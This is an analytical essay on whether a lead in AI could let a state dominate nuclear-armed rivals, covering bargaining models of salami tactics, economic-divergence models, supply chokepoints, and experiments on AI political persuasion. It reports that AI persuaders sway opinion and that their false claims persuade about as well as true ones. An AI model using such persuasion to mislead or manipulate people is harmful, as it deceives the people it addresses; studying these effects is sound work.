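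Suppose a nuclear-armed state has an interest worth 50 to it, such as control of its own financial system, and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. It would accept up to a 50% risk of war to keep the whole interest. Its rival instead demands 25 concessions worth 2 each, perhaps first a licence for a payment service and later access to some banking data. To avoid any one concession, the state would accept a risk of at most 2%. But even the mildest nuclear threat that the rival would notice, such as raising the alert level of a few units, might carry a 3% risk. That is an expected loss of 3 to save something worth 2, so the state concedes. The same calculation applies to each later demand, and after 25 of them the state has lost the whole interest, for which it would have accepted a 50% risk of war.

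### Counting the whole, and running smaller risks

A government that sees the pattern can weigh the combined stakes. If it expects another 24 demands, refusing the first one protects 50 rather than 2, and a 3% risk seems worth taking. Whether it is worth taking depends on how many confrontations there will be before the rival stops making demands.

| What the government does | Total risk of war | Loss it avoids if there is no war | Worth the risk? |
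|---|---|---|---|
| Defends one piece, and the rival comes back for the rest | 3% | 2 | No |
| Defends the first piece, and the rival drops the whole series | 3% | 50 | Yes |
| Defends the first five pieces before the rival drops the series | 14% | 50 | Yes |
| Defends all 25 pieces | 53% | 50 | No, narrowly |
| Defends one piece by a step that carries only a 1% risk | 1% | 2 | Yes |

A government that recognises a pattern of successive demands early is in a strong position, unless its rival is extraordinarily persistent, but one that recognises it late has a harder time because its earlier concessions have taught the rival to expect more. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then fighting when it reached for Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", he writes, since the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas. Similarly,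 a government that has signed ten licences will struggle to explain why the eleventh is worth a nuclear crisis. A government may also be wrong about the pattern. Some rivals want only a few concessions, and a government that treats every request as the start of a long series will run nuclear risks over ordinary trade disputes.

Schelling's graduated risks offer another reply, because they are meant to lower the 3% floor. If a government can find a step that carries only a 1% risk of war, a piece worth 2 becomes worth defending. In the earlier example, the whole interest was worth only 5 to the rival, so each of the 25 pieces is worth 0.2 to it. The rival should therefore abandon a piece rather than accept even a 1% chance of war. It could respond by making smaller demands, each worth less than 1 to the defender, but it would then need more than 50 of them. At two demands a year, the campaign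 would take more than 25 years instead of twelve and a half.

Schelling also points out that salami tactics do not always work. Small intrusions are less inviting if a country sometimes reacts when it does not need to, and he suggests that "an occasional booby trap placed at random" might partly replace a reliable tripwire.

Fearon, whose comparison of nuclear crises to auctions appears above, worked out mathematically when a series of small demands comes to an end. In the model in Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states divide a territory, and each state's share today affects its chance of winning a war tomorrow. In every period one state proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them. In the simplest version a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The proposer then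 takes an extra slice in each period equal to

c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the damage a war would do to the other state, measured against the value of holding the whole territory for one period, and δ is the weight that state gives to the next period compared with the present one. If c is 2 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 2% of the territory. A state that starts with half the territory loses all of it in 25 periods without ever fighting, because no slice is quite worth a war. A state that cares more about the future loses territory more slowly. With δ at 0.95, each slice is 0.5% and the state lasts 100 periods.

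The outcome is different if the odds of winning depend little on resources. Suppose going from almost no territory to almost all of it raises a state's chance of winning only from 40% to 60%. With c at 2 and δ at 0.9, the demands now stop when the state that started with half the territory still has a quarter, because it loses territory much faster than it loses the ability to fight for what remains.

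A secure arsenal has a similar effect, since a state that gives up control of its banking data can still destroy its rival's cities. This is a good reason to expect salami tactics against a nuclear-armed state to stall before they threaten its survival. But nuclear war is also far more destructive than the war in this example, and in Fearon's model a higher cost of war makes the slices larger. In the version where the demands stop, the stopping point disappears once c reaches 4. Fearon's states must either accept a demand or fight an all-out war, and cannot choose to run a small risk of war instead. The outcome for a real nuclear-armed state therefore depends heavily on how small a risk its government can run and still make the rival take notice.

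Fearon also finds that a patient state may fight if the smallest possible slice is too big. Control of the police is much harder to divide than software contracts, so a government might well resist losing it even after giving way on many commercial matters.

Judging a rival's steps as a whole, or running a smaller risk of war, doesn't help a government against a rival that grows through trade. A government can refuse a series of demands because somebody is making them and could stop. In Davidson's case, the steps are purchases that the country's own firms want to make, and each one leaves them better off. Together they produce a large gain as well as a loss of relative position. If the government decides that the loss matters more, it doesn't need nuclear weapons to forbid the purchases, but it then gives up the gains from trade while its rival keeps growing and trading with everyone else.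 Running a 1% risk of war doesn't help either, because the rival has made no demand that the government could refuse. The government would have to insist that the rival stop growing, and the rival would run far greater risks to keep its growth than to win one more licence.

### The demand that goes too far

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises a serious objection to its own strategy: nobody can predict when the other side will consider a demand worth a nuclear war. The decision depends on a leader's view of the regime's chances, on domestic politics and even on personal honour. A leader might put up with a great deal and then react violently to something minor.

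This risk adds up for both the state making the demands and the state resisting them. If each demand has a 1% chance of provoking a nuclear war, 25 demands carry a 22% chance. A rival that values the whole interest at 5 should accept no more than 4.8% in total, or about 0.2% for each demand. No intelligence service can judge a foreign leader's temper that precisely. The essay concludes that the stronger state would need AI that could accurately simulate or manipulate the other side's decisions, and deniable ways to weaken that side. Salami tactics against a nuclear-armed state would therefore be dangerous without a capability that nobody has yet shown, unless the demands stayed very modest.

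### A leadership that no longer wants to resist

Every deterrent threat depends on a leader who wants to make it. In the bargaining model, v is what the leader believes an interest is worth, so a rival could lower it by argument. If a leader who valued an interest at 50 came to value it at 1, the risk of war worth running to keep it would fall from 50% to 1%. If every nuclear step carried at least a 3% risk of war, none would then be worth taking. The rival would have avoided facing a threat even though the weapons still worked.

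The leader could come to believe that the rival's terms are good for the country, or that they are bad but resistance is hopeless. The propaganda in the Taiwan example is meant to convince people that resistance is hopeless. That belief would be fragile if it rested on a false estimate of the military balance, since China's own generals could check the figures. The belief that the terms are good could be more durable, because it is partly a judgement about what future the country should want.

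A rival may find leaders easier to persuade than the public in one respect, because in most nuclear-armed states only a few people decide whether to make a nuclear threat. But those people have intelligence services that look for foreign influence, and their successors might disagree with them while the state still has its warheads. The rival would have to keep persuading each new leadership, or use the time gained to make the country so dependent on it that a later change of mind would come too late.

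*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that superhuman AI would be very persuasive to an ordinary person without help, but treats it as less certain that such AI could sway leaders on vital decisions. It argues that leaders with their own AI advisers should be harder to manipulate, because they would trust those advisers more and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. The essay's main support for these predictions is that algorithms that select online content already influence what people want. The proposed defence also requires an adviser that the rival does not control, so a government could not rely on it if its only capable AI systems came from the rival.

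Neither of the replies to small steps applies to a leader who has changed his mind, because he sees no pattern of losses to add up and does not want to run even a small risk to prevent them. Some changes of mind are also justified, and outsiders might not be able to tell a well-informed decision from a manipulated one.

### Subnuclear dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of a large AI company, use the phrase "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. The phrase seems to cover dominance without attack. It implies that a state could keep a working arsenal and still lose, which contradicts any claim that an arsenal is enough to keep its owner independent.

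But their examples are mostly weapons, and a state attacked with those would have something to retaliate against, though it might not be willing to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. A state that loses its independence through trade or persuasion suffers no such attack. The phrase therefore supports the view that an arsenal can fail to prevent dominance, but gives little support to the claim that dominance would leave nothing to punish.

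Hendrycks and his co-authors do not propose nuclear threats as a solution either. They expect states to respond to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" by sabotaging the rival's AI projects before it gets too far ahead. A lead gained through ordinary commerce would be hard to fit to that description, although a frightened rival might act before establishing whether it fits.

### How much time an arsenal buys

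*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two main views, arguing that an arsenal mostly gives a state more time. A rival that cannot be sure of escaping retaliation hesitates, so the weaker state can improve its AI and find new ways to protect its weapons, which makes the rival hesitate for longer. A state that cannot build or use advanced AI gains nothing from the delay, and the essay predicts that it will eventually lose.

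Much of this reasoning concerns whether the arsenal would survive, including against new missile defences. If the arsenal is certain to survive, the weaker state no longer needs time to protect its weapons, but it still needs time to build substitutes for foreign services and to train advisers, human or artificial, that it can trust. Delay could also hurt the weaker state, because the state that is improving faster gains more from each extra year.

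The essay is about whether the United States could undermine the deterrents of other nuclear-armed states if it had a large lead in AI, and its conclusion differs for each group of states.

China would probably be safe. It has only about 600 warheads, and its submarines, missiles and bombers are less developed than those of the United States or Russia. But it has its own AI industry, which could help its leaders see through foreign persuasion, automate its factories and develop new weapons. The essay treats a domestic AI industry as better protection than a larger arsenal. That judgement is sound even if every warhead is safe, because seeing through persuasion and automating factories don't depend on warheads.

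Russia is in the opposite position, with a huge and varied arsenal but, by the essay's estimate, "approximately zero ability to compete in AI". Unless China or another country supplied it with chips and models, its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete. Its influence through oil and gas would also fade, leaving it with nuclear threats, which the essay calls "binary and unreliable". According to the essay, Russia might then collapse politically without a military defeat, as the Soviet Union did. The essay doesn't estimate how long this would take. Russia also wouldn't need to match the leaders' growth to feed its people and pay its police, so falling far behind might not bring down its government.

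The essay considers the smaller nuclear powers even easier to dominate. They have fewer warheads, though this matters only if a rival could destroy or intercept them, and most of them depend more on other countries. The essay cites China's influence over North Korea through coal and food, and warns that economic obsolescence alone could turn such states into vassals. The North Korean example is weaker than it looks, because China's influence did not stop the nuclear tests, and China has never wanted to risk a collapse by using that influence fully. A distant country that supplied AI to a small nuclear power might be less reluctant to use its full influence, because it would not share a border or expect refugees.

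## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting economic dominance

A foreign AI supplier has little leverage over a nuclear-armed state that can catch up within a few years or buy something nearly as good elsewhere. Other countries have usually caught up with technological leaders, because copying an invention is easier than making it. People who expect AI to be different think a rich country might start to grow faster simply because it is rich, so the gap would keep widening however hard the others worked.

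### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays fixed. In an example from Davidson's Forethought essay, if the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI combined with capable robots could end this pattern, because a country could then spend its output on building more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Davidson represents the result with the equation

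Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is the strength of the feedback. In this equation an economy's growth rate is always k times its current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

Suppose country A starts with an output of 2 and country B with 1, and k is 0.01 a year.

| Year | A's output | B's output | Ratio of A to B | A's growth rate |
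|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

Nearly all of the divergence comes at the end. For 25 years the rival's economy would grow only from twice the size of B's to three times, and B's own economy would be growing throughout, so B's government would have little reason to treat the gap as an emergency. By the time the gap was alarming, B would have only a few years left to respond.

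A's output becomes infinite in year 50, so the equation has to stop being true before then. Davidson expects growth to end when technology reaches its limits, though he thinks factories and machines might by then be able to double in number within weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### Trade, supply chains and precedent

The example assumes each country grows entirely on its own. Countries that trade grow together, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than that of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and would grow faster. With starting outputs of 1 and 3 and the same k, the rest of the world's output would rise from 3 times American output to 21 times in 30 years.

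A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. Davidson thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States now produces about 25% of world output, a third as much as all other countries combined. If its output grew eightfold relative to theirs, its share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

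However, no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a case in which the United States reaches half of world output and then stops trading, which cuts every country's output to a third of what it was. America's share would be unchanged, and it would still be on course to outgrow the rest. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. He suggests that a leader might accept this loss, withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

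Assuming equal losses favors the leader. If the leader had to rediscover how to make ASML's machines, it might lose much more than the countries that already had them, and its share would then fall below half.

Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would trust one another. If 51 people out of 100 can combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. He thinks this would be less of a concern in a bloc with a shared ideology, or in a single country whose government could stop a faction from breaking away.

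### Copying

One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies developed elsewhere.

AI is easy to copy in several ways. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to reason. Davidson argues that publishing this result alone made similar systems far easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built on American training methods for its own reasoning model, R1. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers. Competitors can also buy robots and chips and take them apart.

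Davidson therefore concludes that a leader would have to work hard to stop its technology from spreading. This would slow its own growth in return for a larger share of world output, and many Americans would object to making everyone poorer, including themselves, to dominate other democracies.

Davidson sees two ways such an effort might still come about. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run its government and economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, cutting off Russia and China, among others. Even then, he is "pretty unsure" whether copying would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output.

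Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overrates copying. In his reply to the essay, he argued that people would still study and imitate new products at human speed, even if the leader's AI systems were inventing things 100 times faster than people can. A six-month lead would then equal about 50 years of ordinary progress, and a product would be obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere understood it. Spying would also become harder, because a project staffed by AI systems has few people to recruit.

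Davidson answered that the followers would have AI systems of their own, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing does, because a copier starts with clues. The two disagreed mainly about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson pictured Germany using American or Chinese AI that was nearly as good as the best, while Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best systems to itself. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be an enormous advantage if AI systems were rapidly improving AI (an intelligence explosion), and that German companies might then be unable to keep up. But he expected such an explosion to run out of easy gains while factories still had years of growth ahead, which would give others time to catch up. ASML could also refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

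The speed at which machines can build more machines therefore matters as much as the quality of the software. Davidson did the calculation for a single company that has $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before its rivals have equally good AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of productive capital, the company would have to double its machinery every month ($1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion). Davidson estimates that the doubling time soon after AGI would be about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since said that a company coming out of an intelligence explosion might do considerably better.

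Kokotajlo expects the leader to outgrow everyone else only if nobody attacks it or imposes an effective embargo. Like Davidson, he leaves open whether a nuclear-armed rival would permit that growth.

A leader that wanted to make its lead permanent by capturing the sun's energy would have to do so before it ran out of new technology to discover, because the others would then start to catch up. Space could create dominance, as well as preserve it, only if a country with perhaps 60% of world output could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

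### A model of leads that widen by themselves

At the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled the same question without assuming that growth must accelerate. The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks four gaps between them:

- how good their AI technology is
- how widely they use it
- how much computing hardware they have
- how much other capital they have

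A gap between states in AI quality, use or income can widen the other gaps. Better AI is worth using in more places, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Higher income pays for more data centres, which allow even wider use. But followers copy technology, markets become saturated and hardware takes years to build. A state has a decisive economic advantage when the forces widening its lead are stronger than these limits.

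The simplest version assumes plenty of hardware and quick investment. If x is the technology gap and z the gap in use, both measured in logarithms, then once the leader's head start has ended they change each year by

change in x = ax + bz

change in z = rx + dz

Here b is how much use improves technology, and r is how much better technology increases use. a and d describe how each gap changes on its own, and are negative if it tends to close. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the improvement of AI, and the gap widens without limit. But the gap can also widen when a and d are both negative, if br is greater than ad.

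Sytsma illustrates this with two numerical examples. In the first, progress has stalled, with a and d at −0.25, b at 0.05 and r at 0.1. Then br is 0.005 and ad is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. In the second, a and d are −0.2, but b and r are both 0.9. Then br is 0.81 and ad is 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though others copy its technology quickly.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, since it can't use more AI than its chips will run. But if it uses its extra income to buy chips faster than the follower can, the shortage eventually helps it keep its lead. Slow investment only delays the divergence between the two economies.

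Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between three months and two years, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly.

| Head start | Follower catches up (quick / slow investment) | 100-fold income gap by year 20 (quick / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
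| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached 100-fold. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed how often the follower caught up, which depended almost entirely on the strength of the feedback. For comparison, if two countries start as equals, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years to open a 100-fold gap.

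### Why the shares are not probabilities

The shares in the table depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, especially the range for *a*, so they don't establish that extreme dominance has about an even chance. The range for *a* runs from −0.3 to 0.5, and every value in it was equally likely, so about 62% of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs made up 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap.

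From the published counts, about 2,500 runs must have had a positive a, and 1,942 of these, or nearly 80%, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs did, or about 5%. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance and accepted the rest of the model would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time instead of 50%. The rest of the model is a lot to accept, since b and r range from 0 to 1 only because no evidence exists to narrow them.

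The model also depends partly on Davidson's work. The top value of *a* comes from an estimate by Davidson and Daniel Eth that automating AI research would make software improve three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives about 0.5. This step is loose, because a leader whose software improves at a constant, faster rate pulls ahead by the same amount each year, whereas a positive *a* means that it pulls ahead by more each year.

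The simulations are more useful for comparing ways in which dominance could arise. Sytsma took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, went back to the moment when the leader was five times as rich, and let the follower respond. The strongest response combined denying the leader chips, slowing its construction of data centres and reducing what it learned from use. This averted the 100-fold gap in 11.5% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of the others, although the second figure comes from only about 80 runs. Milder measures, such as keeping the leader's products out of other countries' markets, averted it in fewer than 1% and 19% of runs respectively.

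In the model, acting earlier helped, particularly against an intelligence explosion, where strong denial averted about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early enough. Pressure from a nuclear-armed follower would therefore be most useful while the gap was small, but a government that had so far lost very little would struggle to convince anyone that it would risk nuclear war over its rival's growth. The follower would also need some other way to deny chips to a richer country, and the model doesn't cover how it could get one.

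### The evidence so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", the name historians give to the period when industrialising countries became much richer than the rest. The paper is partly an argument for President Trump's policies, but it collects many of the available figures.

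The Council of Economic Advisers' paper lists forecasts of AI's effect on output that range from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. Even the top figure is far from Davidson's threshold. If AI raised American output by 45% and no other country's at all, the American share of the world economy would rise from about 25% to 33%, and the American economy would go from 15 times the size of Russia's to about 22 times. These forecasts leave out AGI, which the Council treats as largely beyond the paper's scope. The paper does cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year. The disagreement about economic dominance is therefore mostly about whether AI will completely replace human labour.

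So far, the clearest effect of AI on growth has come from building data centres. The council calculates that AI-related investment added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. As the council notes, this figure covers investment before any gain in productivity, so it can't rule out the lowest forecasts of how much more productive AI will make the economy, although the council suggests that it seems to. Heavy spending on data centres doesn't guarantee that they will raise productivity. It is also too early to expect much of a gain, since the productivity gains of the 1990s came largely from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

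The United States has a large lead in resources. The council reports that American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though it also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. In May 2025 the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to a dataset that covered only 10% to 20% of the total. Chinese developers train almost all of their models on American-designed hardware.

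Its lead in the quality of AI models is much smaller. The council quotes a Microsoft report of November 2025, which found that only seven countries had a model among the world's best 200 and that the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months. At about the same time, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It also estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models of any kind by only about three months on average.

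Five of those seven countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, China, France, Britain and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. The other four nuclear-armed states are not among the seven, so they would have to buy or borrow their AI. They are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal in the world.

A delay of several months matters more if AI progresses faster. The Council of Economic Advisers uses an estimate that the length of software task AI can complete had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, a country 11 months behind has systems that can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's can. The UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time closer to four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). At that pace, the leader's systems would handle tasks almost seven times as long as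 those of a country 11 months behind. Kokotajlo expects a stronger version of this effect, though the followers' systems are improving too.

The United States has not made the concerted effort to withhold technology that Davidson thinks dominance would need. Washington tightened its limits on chip sales to China in 2023 and 2024. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The council describes the administration's aim as global dominance through technology exports. The European Union has promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with Washington.

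Exports on this scale will probably help other countries keep up, which makes it harder for the United States to outgrow them. The exports also give those countries more to lose if Washington ever cuts off the supply.

### What greater wealth would buy

Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". Whether the leader could tell the follower what to do depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice, which the model does not include.

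Winter-Levy put his argument about arsenals to Davidson, who agreed that his own essay had overlooked it. Davidson's main answer was that such a large economic lead would eventually produce technology able to eliminate the other side's second-strike capability. That answer fails if the arsenal is certain to survive, and Davidson's model alone doesn't explain why producing 99% of world output would let a country command the rest of the world.

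A more direct source of power is control over something another country cannot easily do without. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how this works in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for payments, data and components tend to run through a few central points, because everyone benefits from using the system that everyone else uses. A government with legal authority over one of those points can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut somebody out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

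Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, which is based in Belgium. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, after pressure from Washington, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law, and Iran lost much of its ability to trade. A government also needs domestic laws that let it use a central point to spy on others or shut them out. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could spy through the internet companies on its territory but had much less legal power to make those companies shut foreigners out. It has that power over AI, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

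A company whose AI systems were used inside another country's ministries could also learn a great deal about that country's plans. If the company's home government could read the other country's negotiating position in advance, it might never need to threaten to cut off access. The victim would have even less to retaliate against than in ordinary spying, because its own officials would have entered the information.

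This kind of power does not require a large share of world output. The Netherlands, home of ASML, produces only about 1% of world output but can hold up the construction of advanced chip factories anywhere. Conversely, a country might produce most of the world's goods and have no such power over a state that bought none of them.

### What limits a supplier's hold

The harm from a cut-off depends first on what the supplier withholds.

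| What the supplier withholds | How soon it hurts | What the customer can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | At once | Another company's service, or an open-weight model it has already downloaded |
| AI chips | Over several years, as existing chips wear out and fall behind | Smuggled, older or home-made chips |
| Payment services | Within days | Other currencies and networks, or barter |

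Substitutes make a large difference in the bargaining model above. Suppose a nuclear-armed state values an interest at 50, would lose 100 in a war, and would lose AI services worth 40 by refusing its supplier's demand. It would then accept only a 10% risk of war to keep the interest, instead of the 50% it would accept if it kept the services. If it could switch to a model that replaced three-quarters of their value, it would lose only 10 by refusing and would accept a 40% risk. An open-weight model that is a few months out of date could therefore improve the state's bargaining position more than additional warheads would. The state would still need chips and electricity to run the model, and engineers who had practised the switch beforehand.

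A state can prepare for a supply cutoff by stockpiling chips and AI models. Chips keep working after sales stop, and a supplier cannot recall a model from the state's own computers. But the state can't stockpile future improvements, so the protection weakens over time, and it weakens faster if AI is improving quickly.

A cut-off also hurts the supplier. Russia stopped most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022. Prices rose sharply, but European governments found other sources. The share of EU gas imports that came through Russian pipelines fell from over 40% in 2021 to about 8% in 2023. Russia lost its best customers, and European governments went on supporting Ukraine. An AI company that shut off one country would similarly give every other foreign customer a reason to look for a second supplier.

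Dependence is also often mutual. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that by 2030 data centres alone could need more than 10% of the present world supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips. China refines nearly all of the world's gallium. In October 2025 China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China seems to have won this concession on technology through its control of minerals, when having nuclear weapons had not been enough to win it.

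These limits would become weaker if the income gap grew as large as it does in many of Sytsma's simulations. Suppose the leader's economy were 100 times the size of the follower's, and trade between them were worth 20% of the follower's output. The same trade would be worth only 0.2% of the leader's output, so a complete break would threaten the follower far more. The follower's minerals would still matter if nobody else had them. Otherwise the leader could stop trading at little loss, and a substitute built by a much poorer country might be too far behind to be much use.

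A very rich country could also pay for what it wanted. If its economy were 100 times the size of the follower's, half of one percent of its output would equal half of the follower's. An offer of that size could buy mining rights, a naval base or a vote at the United Nations from a government that had resisted sanctions, and nuclear weapons would be irrelevant because the government would want to accept. A leader such as Kim Jong Un would be less tempted if the offer required him to give up power soon afterwards, because he would then have little use for the money.

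## Whether AI persuasion could loosen a government's hold at home

A government that can withstand sanctions and turn down money could still lose the loyalty of its own people. To cause this, a rival's AI would have to reach an audience and change people's beliefs for long enough to matter. Those people would then have to act on their new beliefs in ways that weakened the government or swayed its leaders. Good experiments show that AI can change beliefs. There is less evidence about how long the changes last and whether people act on them, and hardly any about whether a hostile state could win an audience or bring down a government this way.

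### How far a conversation moves opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model for about nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved them 9.4 points towards its side, compared with people who had no such conversation. They estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5.

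Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Across about 16,000 text conversations, AI models and several kinds of human persuader argued for the same ten UK policies, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

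| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 people recruited at random | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The AI beat the debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had misled them.

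A large lead in AI would give a rival only a modest lead in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. When they used a second model to pick the most persuasive of a small open model's possible replies, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. A country well behind in AI could therefore build models almost as persuasive as the leader's. The leader's main advantage would be that people in other countries already used its assistants.

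People with settled opinions move much less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade more than 2,300 Americans to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the resulting shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is still more than political advertising usually achieves. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* differ on which candidate's voters moved further, but neither reports a shift above 4 points. Science News adds that the chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. The same experiment moved 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles by about 10 points when the chatbot argued for a candidate they opposed, and a version about legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts also had a double-digit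 effect.

Most people have a settled view of their own government, so the American result is probably the best guide to whether AI could turn them against it. The result could be a poor guide in a dictatorship, where some of the apparent loyalty is fear.

Current AI systems are far from Fearon's one exception, an AGI that could quickly win over huge majorities. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. Debaters had picked these ordinary policy questions because they seemed easy to argue.

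### What remains months later, and whether people act

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect persisted. After one month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 UK study, and about a third remained among American voters, which would be roughly one point.

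A person who used a foreign assistant every day would have many such conversations, and nobody has tested the effect of repetition. Suppose that one conversation a month moves someone by 12.9 points, and that 40% of this effect remains after a month, 15% from the second month to the tenth, and nothing after that. If the effects added up, the person would end up about 35 points from where they began (12.9 × 2.75). The true figure is probably much lower, because the tenth version of an argument rarely moves anyone as far as the first, and people also hear opposing arguments. Still, how often people talk to an AI could matter more than how persuasive it is in any one conversation.

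Changing people's minds is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a short conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Packing a conversation with facts was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

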